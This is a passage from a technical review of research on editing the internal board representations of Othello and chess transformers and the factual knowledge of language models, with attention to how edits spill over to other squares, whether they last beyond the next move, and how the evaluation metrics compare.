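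Board edits will probably transfer between move orders, because the same vectors already work in thousands of different games. But this expectation is based on average scores for edited models, and the similarity test adds little evidence for it.

### The other squares

An edit to c2 should leave the other 63 squares alone, but the overlap between probe directions makes side effects likely. Suppose that a researcher changes square A by adding a multiple of its vector, w_A, to the stream. The probe's score for a different square, B, then changes by

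α(w_A · w_B)

where α is the strength of the edit. This is zero only if the two vectors are perpendicular.

Karvonen's evidence that deleting the c2 pawn blurred the other pawns is a single set of heat maps. The probe may still predict a pawn on a square where the pawn looks less distinct, and Karvonen doesn't report how often an edit changed the probe's top prediction for a square.

#### An edit that flips the wrong disc

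Baldwin's *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, a report from a research fellowship at the University of Chicago, gives a clearer case. Baldwin trained a model with the same design as Li and colleagues' Othello model, using 5 million random games, and edited it with linear probes. In one position, he flipped the disc in the corner, A1, from white to black. This should not have affected any legal move. But the directions for A1 and B2 overlap, and the edit also flipped B2, the next disc on the diagonal. The model then gave a low probability to B4, which was still legal.

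If the edit had changed only what the probe reported about B2, the model would have kept playing B4. It stopped playing B4, so the edit changed more than the probe's reading. Baldwin points out that the model's moves, though wrong for the board he wanted, were right for the board it had after the edit.

The cause of the overlap is less certain. Baldwin found that probe directions for adjacent squares are usually more alike than those for distant squares. The model may represent neighbouring squares in similar ways. Or the probe may have learned that the disc on B2 is a weak clue to the disc on A1, and included that clue in A1's direction. A better probe could reduce the overlap only in the second case. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) describes the Othello model's representation of the board as built from two kinds of vector, one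 for the square and one for the colour of the disc. If that is right, the overlap between two squares depends on how similar the model's own vectors for those squares are.

The A1 example shows that an edit can spill over, but not how often this happens. Baldwin expected more careful tuning to correct it, and in another position he flipped two discs at once with almost perfect results. The top-N set error reported by Li and colleagues is a better guide to frequency. It covers legal moves anywhere on the board, so a missing B4 would count as a mistake. At least 94% of their edits on natural boards produced no mistakes, so spillover changed the set of legal moves in at most 6%.

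Othello's headline score therefore already partly tests locality. It misses only spillover that leaves the next legal moves unchanged. The chess scores miss much more, because a chess model can misplace a bishop and still pass the test by moving a pawn.

#### Replacing the whole board

Baldwin thought that spillover would make it impractical to change ten or more discs by adding separate vectors, so he also tried replacing the entire board. His probe turns an activation vector of 512 numbers into 192 scores, three for each square (empty, the player's own disc or the opponent's). He chose scores describing the new board and used the probe's pseudo-inverse, a matrix that approximately reverses the calculation, to find a matching activation vector. He replaced the residual stream after one layer with this vector. The method solves for all the squares together, so it accounts for the overlap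 between their vectors.

The probe has 192 scores, so it can describe at most 192 of the stream's 512 dimensions, and the replacement erases whatever the model had stored in the other 320 or more. The model's predictions still came close to the legal moves on the new board.

Baldwin ran roughly 28,000 of these replacements and measured the probability the model gave to illegal moves. Replacing the board after layer 4 or 5 worked best. When he replaced it much earlier, the model mostly went back to the board in the transcript, probably because attention was still bringing in information from the original moves. When he did so much later, the new vector lacked calculations the model needed to choose its move.

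These replacements also come closest to a move-order test on an edited model. Baldwin combined every partial sequence from one game with every board from another, so he wrote each board into many different transcripts. However, he reports the average error by layer, not how much the error varied between transcripts for the same board. A single pair of games with 59 positions each, tested at all 8 layers, would give 59 × 59 × 8 = 27,848 replacements. If the total arose this way, it covers very few independent boards.

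#### From accurate squares to accurate boards

Locality tests can be lenient or strict for boards, just as they can for facts. A lenient score is the share of squares that are right, while a strict one is the share of boards with every square right. The best probe on Karvonen's 16-layer model reads 99.6% of squares correctly. If errors on different squares were independent, the share of whole boards it reads correctly would be

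0.996⁶⁴ ≈ 77%

For the 8-layer model, at 99.1% of squares, the result is only 56%.

Errors are unlikely to be independent, but 99.6% accuracy per square still means an average of 64 × 0.4% = 0.256 wrong squares per board. At most 25.6% of boards can therefore contain a mistake, so at least 74.4% must be entirely right. The true figure could be well above 77%, because when several errors fall on the same board, more boards have none. For example, if the probe puts a knight on the wrong square, it makes two errors on one board.

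*R-CNN-Based Chess Position Recognition* (2026) offers a check of the independence assumption. It tests a system that reads chess positions from images. The system identified 99.57% of squares correctly and recovered 76.61% of boards without mistakes, almost exactly what independent errors would give. That system gets an image of the board, whereas a game model must infer the board from the moves.

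Walker and Lyons (2026) offer a closer comparison in *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*. They trained transformers and other networks on 10 million human games to output the complete position after every move. Each position has 75 labels, one for each of the 64 squares and the rest for details such as the player to move and castling rights. A prediction counts as correct only if all 75 labels are right.

| System | Labels per position | Labels right | Whole positions, if errors were independent | Whole positions, measured |
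|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on 16-layer chess model | 64 | 99.6% | 77% | Not reported |
| Probe on 8-layer chess model | 64 | 99.1% | 56% | Not reported |
| Image recognition | 64 | 99.57% | 76% | 77% |
| 1-layer transformer, human games | 75 | 95.83% | 4% | 27% |
| 2-layer transformer, human games | 75 | 99.45% | 66% | 74% |
| 6-layer transformer, random games | 75 | 99.33% | 60% | 73% |

The transformers' errors cluster, so the simple calculation underestimates how many whole boards they get right. When the 2-layer transformer got a position wrong, it made about 1.6 mistakes on average. If the errors of Karvonen's probes cluster in the same way, the probes read more than 77% of whole boards correctly, though probably still well under 99.6%.

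A larger transformer, with 6 layers, got 99.96% of whole positions right on human games, which is much better. But Walker and Lyons trained it to output the board, while Karvonen's models learned only to predict moves. The same transformer got only 72.93% right on random games, which also last much longer. In a separate test with random games cut to the length of human ones, the largest networks of all four types scored between 96.60% and 99.03%, so unfamiliar positions are evidently harder to track even at the same length. Board edits can also create unfamiliar positions, so accuracy on human games may overstate the best accuracy to expect after an edit.

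These figures also show that a next-move test reveals little about other squares. The probe may give the wrong state for a square on up to a quarter of boards, but only about 0.1% of the unedited 16-layer model's moves are illegal. Either the model represents the board more accurately than the probe reads it, or most errors about a square don't affect the next move. In the second case, an edit could damage several squares and still leave the legal-move rate high.

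A strict locality test would use a probe to read all the other squares before and after each edit, then report the share of boards on which none changed. Comparing the model's readings before and after the edit, as Liu and colleagues recommend for fact edits, would keep the probe's ordinary mistakes from counting against the edit. Researchers should take the readings some layers after the edit, because adding a probe's own vector immediately changes that probe's scores, whether or not the model uses the change. Nobody is known to have published this measurement.

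### Checks, pins and opened lines

In Othello, a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. Whether flipping one disc changes a move's legality therefore depends on other discs, much as the answer to a multi-hop question depends on several facts. The full-set test already covers these consequences.

A board edit can have a wider range of consequences in chess. Removing a piece can open a line for a queen, rook or bishop, as when the queen on d3 gains the move to c2. It can also put a king in check, which makes any move that leaves the king in check illegal, or pin another piece, which then can't make a move that would expose its own king.

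The standard chess test deletes the piece that the model is about to move, so it covers opened lines to some extent but almost never covers new checks. If the move is legal, the piece can normally leave its square without exposing its king. The main exception is a piece that moves along the line between its king and an attacker, where it still blocks the attack or captures the attacker. The test therefore misses most of the cases in which a deletion would change the legal moves most.

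A test of checks would instead delete a pinned piece. Suppose a white knight on e2 is the only piece between the white king on e1 and a black rook on e8. The knight can't move, so an unedited model should almost never move it. Deleting the knight puts the king in check and makes most of white's other moves illegal. An unedited model would presumably score badly on the target board, so an edit would have plenty of room to improve the score. An edit that only stops the model from moving a piece from e2 would pass the standard test, but it would achieve nothing here because the model was not going to move the knight anyway.

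Deleting a piece in the standard test can pin another piece. Suppose that a white bishop on e2 and a white knight on e5 stand between the white king on e1 and a black rook on e8, with nothing else on the file. Either piece can move, because the other still protects the king. If a researcher deletes the knight, the bishop is pinned and can't move at all. To account for the pin, the model has to combine the empty square on e5 with the positions of the three remaining pieces. If it failed, LMPM would fall for that position, since any probability on e2 would count as illegal, but averaging over thousands of simpler positions would hide the drop. The 498,058 interventions by Davis and colleagues probably include some positions like this, and researchers could score them separately without making new edits.

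As far as is known, nobody has tested an edited chess board on checks or pins in this way. The ceiling for such a test is high, since 99.9% of unedited models' moves are legal under all the rules together.

#### Editing a pin directly

The closest experiment, in the 2026 case study *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence*, edits a chess model's representation of a pin but not of the pieces. The model is a 270-million-parameter transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained to judge moves without searching ahead, and it receives the position directly rather than a transcript of moves. A linear probe on the model's activations detected whether a position contained a pin much more accurately than the same kind of probe on an untrained model or on the raw board.

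The researchers then edited the model using the average difference between activations with and without a pin. The model estimates how good a position is by choosing among a set of value ranges, and the edit changed these estimates. By the usual standards, this would suggest that the model uses its record of pins.

Two controls weakened that interpretation. As a placebo, the researchers used a direction for a broader pattern, a king lined up with a rook, bishop or queen, whether or not there was a pin. At the same strength, the placebo had a larger effect, even though its direction was nearly perpendicular to the pin direction. The pin edit also often moved the model's estimate into a different range but rarely changed its recommended move. In both this model and a 9-million-parameter version, the probe was most accurate at a different layer from the one where edits had the most effect.

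These results don't show that board edits fail on pins. A pin should follow from the positions of the pieces, and an edit that deletes a piece leaves the model to compute the pin. The best move may also be the same with or without a pin, so an unchanged recommendation is not necessarily a failure. The pin study does undermine reliance on random directions as a control, like those that Davis and colleagues used, because its placebo was a direction with its own meaning and outperformed the direction under test.

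A similar problem arose with Maia-3, another chess transformer. In *fork around and find out part 3 interpreting the knight*, researchers re-examine a component they had called a "fork detector", after the tactic in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. Causal evidence had supported that description, but more carefully designed probes showed that the component mostly discourages pointless knight moves.

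Tests of rule consequences on edited boards should therefore include a placebo edit that doesn't change the consequence being tested. In the example with the bishop on e2, a researcher could delete White's other knight, which is off the e-file, and check that the model still treats the bishop as free to move. If this edit made bishop moves just as unlikely, the pin would not explain the result.

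## How to test an edit beyond the next move

Board-edit scores normally cover only the next move, so they don't show whether the model would still treat the c2 pawn as missing one move later. That is doubtful, because the transcript still has the pawn on c2 and the model recomputes the board with each new token.

### Why a board edit may not last

Li and colleagues describe a model's activations as a grid, with one column for each token and one row for each layer. Their best Othello edit changes only the top five of the eight rows in the last column. Twenty moves into a game, the edit changes five of the grid's 160 vectors, and the other 155 still reflect the original game.

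When the next move arrives, the model adds a column. It computes each vector in that column from the row below, using the new token and the tokens before it. An edit to rows 4 to 8 therefore has a limited reach:

- The first four rows of the new column draw only on rows that nobody edited, so they reflect the original board.
- From the fifth row up, attention can draw on the edited vectors for the previous move, but also on the unedited vectors for all the other moves.
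- The edited vector in the eighth row has no further effect, because only the previous prediction used it.

The edit reaches even this far only if the program keeps the edited activations in memory. If the program runs the whole transcript through the model again for the next move, the edit is lost.

The change of turn is another obstacle, because a disc that counts as "mine" at one move counts as "theirs" at the next. Karvonen trained separate sets of probes for white's and black's moves for this reason. For an edit to persist, a model would have to convert the edited record to the other player's point of view, because copying it unchanged would give the wrong answer.

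A model can revert to the original board even within a single prediction. A later layer restored the disc that Li and colleagues had flipped, and the position in the transcript mostly overrode Baldwin's early board replacements.

#### Where an edit would have to cut

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* explains these failures with the idea of a cut, a set of activations that all information from the input must pass through to reach the output. In a transformer, the vectors of all the tokens at one layer form a cut if researchers take them after the layer adds its result to the residual stream. If an edit made all of these vectors fit the target board, no information about the original board could reach the prediction.

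The Othello edit changes only the last token's vector at each layer, so information about the original board leaks in from the other tokens. According to the same analysis, this is why editing several layers works better than editing one, since each edit blocks only some of that information. The analysis also suggests that someone might yet invent a strong single-layer edit that covers every token.

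At the last layer, the prediction depends only on the final token's vector, so no other vector needs editing. But an edit there comes too late for the model to recompute its moves.

Even an edit that rewrote every token's vector at a middle layer, such as layer 5, would remove the original board's influence from only one prediction. The next token enters at the bottom of the model, and its first five layers draw on the lower layers of the earlier tokens, which still encode the original game. By the time the new token reaches layer 5, its vector contains the original board again. To prevent this, a researcher would have to edit each new token as it arrives or change the transcript itself.

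#### How many tokens the chess edits cover

Karvonen doesn't say how many token positions his board edit changes. His model writes one character at a time, so a queen move to c2 takes three characters, "Qc2". The edit must either persist from the first character to the last or act again on each one. His high legal-move rate shows that the edit works for a whole move, but not in which of these two ways.

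He does give this detail for a different edit, which adds a vector for playing strength. That edit acts on every token because it changes a constant that the model adds at each layer. He notes that adding a vector to this constant has the same effect as adding it to the residual stream, so he could have made the board edit this way too. The question hardly arises for Davis and colleagues' edits, because LMPM scores only one token.

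### Two ways to play on

A one-off test would edit the board once, keep the altered activations in memory and let the game continue. A repeated test would make the edit again before every prediction, as follows:

1. Delete a piece and let the edited model choose a move.
2. Play the move on the target board with a chess program, then add the opponent's reply.
3. Compare the updated target board with the board implied by the transcript, and edit every square on which they differ, using the vectors for the player to move.
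4. Check whether the model's next move is legal on the updated target board, and repeat.

Failure on the one-off test would show only that the model had rebuilt its board from the transcript. A model with an accurate board ought to do this, so failure wouldn't count against the claim that the model uses its board to choose moves. Success would be more surprising, because it would mean that the model carries an earlier board forward instead of relying on the recorded moves.

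Failure on the repeated test would be more damaging, because a fresh edit can't have worn off. Either the vectors would work less well in the new positions, or their side effects and the growing conflict with the transcript would be making the predictions worse. A comparison game could help tell these apart. If an unedited model also predicts poorly after a transcript that legally reaches the target board, the difficulty comes from the position rather than the edit.

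Li et al. and Karvonen score their board edits only on the next move, so their results don't settle either question. Karvonen's playing-strength vector shows that an edit can stay in place throughout a game without ruining the model's play. He applied the vector in 5,000 games against the chess program Stockfish, using settings at which more than 98% of the model's moves stayed legal. In games that began with 20 random moves, the 16-layer model's win rate rose from 16.7% to 43.2%. But the same vector works for every position, whereas a board edit has to change as the pieces move.

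#### Which moves to count

A model could keep passing either test for many rounds after the edit had disappeared. Karvonen's one-move test avoids this problem by deleting the piece that the model is about to move. A few moves later, however, the model may be unlikely to move the deleted c2 pawn, and almost all its moves will be legal with or without the pawn. Researchers should therefore grade the unedited model on the same positions and report separate results for moves that are legal on only one of the two boards.

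The two boards can also become identical, for example if the queen on d3 later moves to c2, where the deleted pawn stood. A model that updates its board by placing the queen on c2 will have no pawn there, whether or not the edit has lasted. In Othello, the boards can instead come to differ on more squares, because one flipped disc changes which discs later moves capture. The repeated test would then have to edit several squares at once, and the overlap between those squares' vectors would matter more.

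Comparing the edited and unedited models would be easier if both received the same later moves. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, built a set of games like this for a different purpose. They made 34,546 versions of 3,923 Othello games, changing one move in each version and keeping all the moves before and after it. Some of the substitutes were legal and some were illegal. They warn that the later moves were played on the original board, so those moves can't be graded for legality. A persistence test could avoid this problem by using only continuations that are legal on both boards.

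Their work also gives a scale for measuring how much of an edit remains. In 1,000 positions, they compared a move that flips a particular disc with a legal move that doesn't. The probe's scores for that disc differed by about 14 units on average between the two moves. A researcher could measure the same difference between an edited and an unedited run, first at the edit and then several moves later. If the difference started near 14 and soon fell to zero, the edit would have worn off.

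The test should also control for how long a disc has been in its current state. Li and colleagues found that medium-sized probes read a disc best when it had been in its current state for some time, but not for too long. They infer that the model is slow to represent changes and later loses some of them. A researcher who finds a weaker signal ten moves after an edit should therefore compare the edited disc with one that changed colour in ordinary play ten moves earlier.

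### How long unedited models keep to the rules

An edited model can't reasonably be expected to play legally for longer than the same model without an edit. For Othello, this ceiling is high. Cao, Hindupur and Ba had the model trained on random games play 1,000 games against itself, choosing each move in proportion to its own probabilities. They left illegal moves in the record and let the model continue. In 885 games, all 58 moves that the model generated were legal. If every move had the same chance of being legal, that chance would be

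0.885^(1/58) ≈ 99.8%

They also report a 7.1% cumulative chance of at least one illegal move by late in the game, calculated from the model's probabilities. This figure covers all the moves up to that point, not just the late ones. It is lower than the 11.5% of games that contained an illegal move, but the calculation leaves out positions in which the player to move has to pass.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports a much steeper decline. Yuan and Søgaard trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, some from scratch and some already trained on ordinary language, and tested them on producing one move or two moves in a row. The ranges below cover all the models trained on each full dataset.

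| Training games | Error rate, one move | Error rate, two moves |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Below 0.1% | 2.8% to 6.2% |
| Championship | 3.3% to 13.7% | 21.9% to 37.2% |

If the two moves were independent, the error rate should at most double. For GPT-2 trained from scratch on championship games, it should have risen from 5.6% to about 11%, but it rose to 28.1%. For the models trained on random games, it should have stayed below 0.2%.

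Yuan and Søgaard conclude that one-move tests miss a real weakness in longer play. For random games, that conclusion is hard to reconcile with the 885 legal games. If 2.8% to 6.2% of two-move sequences contained an error, and a 58-move game consisted of 29 independent pairs, only 16% to 44% of games would be legal throughout, but 88.5% were. The two teams used different models and may have generated the second move differently, so the two-move figures are better read as a warning about test set-up than as a general limit on accuracy.

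#### Chess models under pressure

Balogh and Jelasity tested longer play in chess by starting each run from 10 moves of a training game and continuing until the model made an error or the run ended. In some runs the model played both sides. In others it played black, and white chose legal moves at random or looked for the move most likely to provoke an illegal reply. The table covers two models trained on next-token prediction, both of which made legal moves about 99.9% of the time in ordinary games.

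| Share of runs that ended in an error | Model trained on 10 million random games | Model trained on 16 million human games |
|---|---|---|
| The model plays both sides | 26.3% | 42.7% |
| White plays random legal moves | 67.3% | 10.7% |
| White tries to provoke an illegal move | 97.2% | About 39% |
| The same, after 60 random opening moves | Not reported | 86.4% |

The results were similar for other models. The strongest opponent provoked an error in at least 61.6% of runs against each of the 12 models trained on the three largest datasets when the models sampled from their four most likely tokens. In ordinary games, between 99.75% and 99.98% of these models' moves were legal.

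However, these figures count a wrong prediction that the game has ended as an error. Against the model trained on random games, the strongest opponent provoked an illegal move in 44.5% of runs and a false ending in 50.2%. When white played the legal moves that the human-game model rated most likely, false endings occurred in 21.2% of runs and illegal moves in 3.0%. About 70% of that model's training games had stopped early, usually because a player resigned, so predicting an early end is a fair guess about human games even when the rules of chess don't require the game to end.

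Tests of edited boards should also stay well within the length of the training games, so that a weakness with long transcripts isn't mistaken for a failed edit. Balogh and Jelasity left out training games longer than 150 moves, counting each player's moves separately. Many of their models became very unreliable once a run passed that length, especially those trained to spread probability evenly over the legal options. When these models played both sides, more than 86% of runs ended in an error, but the errors often came late.

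The adversarial results are too severe to serve as a ceiling, since ordinary play contains no opponent searching for the worst possible position. The effect of the random openings is more relevant, because a board edit also creates positions that are rare or absent in the model's training data. As the random openings grew from 20 moves to 60, counting both players' moves, the human-game model made more errors against the same opponent. A suitable ceiling would come from unedited games as unusual as the edited ones.

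The kind of illegal move a model makes can help to distinguish a lost edit from ordinary weak play. If a deleted pawn has returned to the model's board, the model will sometimes move it, which Balogh and Jelasity class as moving a piece that doesn't exist. Their unedited models more often chose a piece that had no legal move, or broke a rule by jumping over a piece or castling illegally. A rise in moves by the deleted pawn would point to a lost edit, while a rise in the other errors would suggest that the edit had damaged the model's play.

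### How errors compound

Suppose that a researcher repeats an edit before every move and that each move has an independent 92% chance of being legal, the rate that Karvonen measured for one move. The chance that every move so far is legal falls quickly:

- after five moves, 0.92⁵ ≈ 66%
- after ten moves, 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 43%

The unedited model makes a legal move 99.9% of the time, so its chance of making ten in a row is about 99%. A gap of 8 percentage points between the edited and unedited models on one move becomes a gap of 56 points over ten, even though the edited model's success rate per move hasn't changed. A long test can therefore make board edits look poor, just as a test of several connected facts can make fact edits look poor.

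Othello edits would probably hold up much better. Li and colleagues measured 0.12 errors per case. Half of these errors, or 0.06 per case, are illegal squares among the model's N most likely moves, where N is the number of legal moves. If a position has ten legal moves and the model chooses evenly among its top ten, it will pick an illegal one about 0.6% of the time. If ten such moves are independent, they will all be legal in about 94% of games.

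The assumption of independence is doubtful for several reasons, some of which would raise the estimated share of error-free games and some of which would lower it. Some edits are probably much harder than others, for example because the chosen strength doesn't suit the position. Failures would then be concentrated in fewer games, leaving more games free of errors. If each game had its own fixed chance of a legal move, and the average was 92%, the share of games with ten legal moves would lie between 43%, if every game had the same chance, and 92%, if 8% of games failed at once and the rest never failed.

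Karvonen's figure also comes from a demanding test, because the model was about to move the deleted piece. Later moves may depend less on that piece, which would raise the legal-move rate even if the edit no longer had much effect.

Other effects could make the rate fall over time. Every move adds to a transcript that doesn't match the target board, and the model may play moves that the transcript makes impossible. Cao, Hindupur and Ba report that Vafa and colleagues found that the Othello model trained on championship games produced mostly invalid games when even a small share of its moves was replaced with other legal moves. An edited chess model trained on human games could be just as fragile. The 43% therefore illustrates how quickly a small error rate adds up, but is a poor prediction of what a repeated edit would achieve.

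### Long text after a fact edit

Having a language model write a longer text after a fact edit is like having a game model play on after a board edit. For example, a researcher edits the model to place the Space Needle in Paris, asks it for several paragraphs about the tower, and checks whether the text ever places it in Seattle, either openly or by implication, such as by describing the view over Puget Sound. *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (Rosati et al., 2024) studies this kind of test.

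Shorter tests suggest that fact edits also become less reliable as the model generates more text. When Yang and colleagues let answers run past the length of the correct answer, scores fell, partly because of repetition. In *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, some edited models contradicted themselves within a conversation.

Once a language model has written that the Space Needle is in Paris, that sentence stays in the context and supports the edit, much as a new fact in the prompt would. But if the model mentions Seattle even once, that mention supports the old fact in later sentences. In a chess game, by contrast, the moves before the edit still imply the original board, and most new moves are legal on both boards and so do little to support the edit.

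A weight edit also takes effect every time the model processes the subject's name, so a long-text test is closer to the repeated board test than to the one-off test. Comparing a long-text test with a board edit made only once would put the board edit at a disadvantage from the start.

Long texts and long games can both make an edit look more successful than it was, because the model's own choices determine which consequences of the edit appear. A language model can describe the Space Needle's height without mentioning a river, and a chess model can avoid the part of the board that changed. A passage can therefore be consistent without containing any consequence of the edit. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking for particular content, such as directions to the tower from the nearest station.

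The length of a text in tokens is also a poor measure of its difficulty. A passage with ten statements that depend on the new fact gives the model ten chances to contradict the edit, while a much longer passage may contain only two. If each statement has a 92% chance of agreeing with the edit and errors are independent, the passage with ten statements would be fully consistent 43% of the time, and the passage with two 85% of the time. A fair comparison would match the number of statements that depend on the edited fact with the number of moves at which the original and target boards allow different choices.

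The test would also need an unedited control on the language side, like the 1,000 Othello games, because language models sometimes contradict themselves about facts that nobody has changed. Suppose an unedited model contradicts itself in 10% of passages about the Space Needle in Seattle, and an edited model does so in 15%. The edited model is only 5 percentage points less consistent, so a score of 85% on its own would make the edit look worse than it is.

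## How to separate the metric from the editing method

Testing both kinds of edit the same way would close the gap only if the difference in metrics caused it. Board edits and fact edits also differ in what researchers change and how they change it, so a gap could remain under any metric. Published work mostly covers temporary edits to game models and permanent edits to language models, so comparing the two directly mixes at least four other differences with the difference in metrics.

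| Difference | Board edits | Fact edits | Which side it should favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of the change | Activations, for one run | Weights, for every later run | Board edits on the next prediction, fact edits on later ones |
| Origin of the edited item | The model works it out from the transcript | The weights store it from training | Board edits, if the weights store a fact's consequences separately |
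| Model | Small, trained on one game | General | Unclear, since a small model has less to damage but also less capacity |
| World | Complete rules fix every consequence | Training text states some consequences and omits others | Board edits |

### The same change in weights or activations

ROME's own equation shows how little the first difference matters on the edited prompt. When the edited layer receives a key k, it returns

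Ŵk = Wk + s(k)(v\* − Wk\*), with s(k) = (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*

For the subject's own key, s = 1, so adding the vector v\* − Wk\* to the layer's output at the last token of "Space Needle" would give the same output as editing the weights. ROME therefore works like an activation edit that repeats whenever the subject's key appears.

For other keys, the layer adds the same vector multiplied by s(k). If s(k) is well above zero for another landmark's key, the edit also affects facts about that landmark, and these effects can add up over many edits. Permanence can explain this kind of damage, but it can't easily explain why an edited model fails to name the river in the Space Needle's city, because that question contains the subject's name and triggers almost the same change with either kind of edit.

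An activation edit should do better on such questions only if it acts at a different place or adds a different vector.

### Activation edits of facts

Cao and colleagues built an activation edit called MEGA that differs from ROME in both respects. They collect last-token activations from a set of source prompts and a set of target prompts, then fit a linear map from the source activations to the target activations. MEGA applies this map over a range of middle and late layers when a new prompt is close enough to the edited one, and otherwise leaves the model unchanged.

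The team tested MEGA on the same models and questions as ROME. On CounterFact, it raised the paraphrase score from 80% to 93% on GPT-2 XL and from 81% to 91% on Llama 2. The RippleEdits results were mixed:

| Model and method | New fact installed | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 96% | 22% | 0% | 27% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEGA | 80% | 28% | 45% | 32% |
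| Llama 2, ROME | 99% | 20% | 4% | 53% |
| Llama 2, MEGA | 82% | 7% | 25% | 33% |

MEGA did much better on compositionality II but not consistently better on compositionality I, perhaps because the two kinds of question have different kinds of answer. When an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, a compositionality II question asks for the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, so the right answer is the name that the edit installed. The compositionality I question asks for the sibling's profession, so its answer is not that name. An edit that simply pushes the model towards the new name could pass the compositionality II question without helping on the compositionality I question.

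Other results fit this explanation. MEGA's new answers survived 97% to 100% of prompts that disputed them, compared with 3% to 41% for ROME. On Llama 2, MEGA also did worse than ROME at preserving other facts about the subject, as we would expect if it sometimes pushed the new name into answers where it didn't belong.

The comparison also favours MEGA. Cao and colleagues fitted MEGA to 100 rewordings of each edit in RippleEdits and 10 prompts about its logical implications, while ROME's optimiser used no prompts about implications. Some of the gain on compositionality II may come from this extra material. The GPT-2 XL scores on that criterion are all multiples of 5%, so they may be based on as few as 20 questions.

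MEGA also installed fewer of the new facts. The RippleEdits scores seem to cover only edits that installed the new fact, because sets of edits that mostly failed still scored high. If so, overall success on compositionality I with GPT-2 XL was about 0.80 × 28% = 22% for MEGA and 21% for ROME.

Moving the edit from weights to activations therefore didn't bring fact edits close to the 81% to 98% gains of board edits. But MEGA differs from a board edit in where it acts. For RippleEdits on GPT-2 XL, it acted on the last 17 of 48 layers, whereas Othello edits must leave enough later layers to recompute the moves. ROME changes the subject's representation at an earlier layer, so it is arguably closer to a board edit.

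### Weight edits in a small, closed world

The opposite combination would be a weight edit to a chess or Othello model, but no known study has tried one. In the closest experiment, *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2024) applied ROME to a two-layer transformer trained on an artificial world of 2,048 entities arranged in three different circular orders. Each fact gives an entity's neighbour one to four steps away in either direction. The facts within each circle constrain one another, as the squares and rules of a board game do.

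Before editing, the model recalled 94% to 99% of the facts, depending on the circle. It also answered 79% to 94% of questions that combined two relations in ways it hadn't seen during training. Nishi and colleagues then corrected facts the model had learned wrongly and, in separate edits, replaced a true neighbour with a false one. The table shows the average percentage-point change in accuracy on relations the editor was supposed to preserve.

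| ROME edit | Recall of single facts | Questions combining two relations |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects a wrong fact | −22.6 | −31.9 |
| False neighbour, 1 step from the true one | −1.9 | −5.3 |
| False neighbour, 2 steps away | −66.7 | −71.2 |
| False neighbour, 4 steps away | −75.4 | −78.9 |

Weight edits can be unsafe even in a small model with complete rules. The edits also distorted the circular arrangement of the entities in the model's activations, and models with more distortion lost more accuracy. Nishi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used MEMIT to change the order of the months in Llama 3.

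The false edits are harsher than board edits in one respect. Changing a single neighbour contradicts other facts about the circle, so no consistent world matches the edit, whereas flipping an Othello disc always leaves a board with definite legal moves. But edits that corrected a wrong fact still did considerable damage, even though they made the model's facts more consistent.

The experiment also stores its facts in the weights, so it keeps two of the features that distinguish fact edits from board edits. Its scores measure damage to existing knowledge, but not whether the model updated what follows from the edited fact. An editing method designed for models with dozens of layers may work poorly on a two-layer model.

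### Facts that a model reads from its context

A language model can use a new fact stated in its prompt rather than one stored in its weights, much as a game model works from its transcript. Cohen and colleagues found that such in-context edits beat ROME, which edits the weights, on questions about a fact's consequences. This suggests that it matters whether the model gets the fact from its prompt or its weights.

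Cao and colleagues found nearly the opposite with a method that places 16 worked examples in the prompt. The model gave the new fact in 96% of cases on GPT-2 XL and 93% on Llama 2, but scored only 9% and 6% on compositionality I, and 1% and 5% when a question used another name for the subject. It would be strange for a model with the new fact about Prince's sibling in its prompt to fail almost every time the question called him "Prince Roger Nelson". The prompt format or the scoring may be at fault, so this result is weak evidence against Cohen and colleagues' finding.

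Unlike board edits, however, in-context edits change the input. A closer counterpart would be an edit to a language model's internal representation of a situation described in the text. For example, a story might say that Anna moved a key from a red box to a blue one. A researcher would leave the story unchanged, edit the activations to represent the key as still in the red box, and ask the model where Anna should look.

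*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* describes a 2021 experiment in which Li, Nye and Andreas gave a language model English descriptions of a series of actions and found evidence that its activations represented the resulting state of the described world. Their readings of that state were well above chance but far from perfectly accurate. The model had also received extra training on this restricted domain, and nothing showed that the same representation mattered for other text. An edit to a language model might therefore do worse than a board edit simply because researchers can't read the state as precisely.

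### Smaller models and models of several games

Small size does not seem to make a game model easier to edit. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained Othello transformers with one to eight layers and found that the smallest was the hardest to edit. Yet this model, with one layer and one attention head (a unit that gathers information from earlier tokens), chose legal moves about 95% of the time, and linear probes could read the board from its activations.

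To test whether the models used that board, Hazineh and colleagues took positions with two possible next moves. They played one move, edited the activations to match the board after the other, and compared the model's predictions with those it made when the other move was played. The edit had no useful effect in the one-layer models. A model with four layers and one head responded much like the eight-layer model.

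The one-layer result shows that researchers can read a board that the model doesn't use at that point. It is weaker evidence about the effect of model size, because a one-layer model has no later layer to recompute the moves after an edit. Board edits evidently need some depth, but a fairly small model is deep enough.

Training on one game may also make the task easier, because a general model has to handle many kinds of text. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) tested a modest version of this problem by training transformers on 40 million games, half from each of two rule sets. In one variant of Othello, a move flips only the two outermost discs of a captured line. In another, captured discs disappear and a player can place a disc next to any of their own.

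Board edits still worked when Chawla and colleagues flipped or erased discs by adding probe vectors at all eight layers and scored the results by top-N set error. Vectors from probes trained on standard Othello changed the predictions for the other game's boards nearly as well as vectors from that game's own probes. The two games therefore share much of one board representation.

The model handles the difference between the rule sets separately. The team took opening sequences that are legal in both standard Othello and the variant that flips fewer discs, and looked at next moves that only one of the games allows. Of the probability the model gave to those moves, 48% went to the ones legal only in standard Othello. Steering a small group of components in the fourth and fifth layers raised this share to 68% or lowered it to 1%, depending on the direction.

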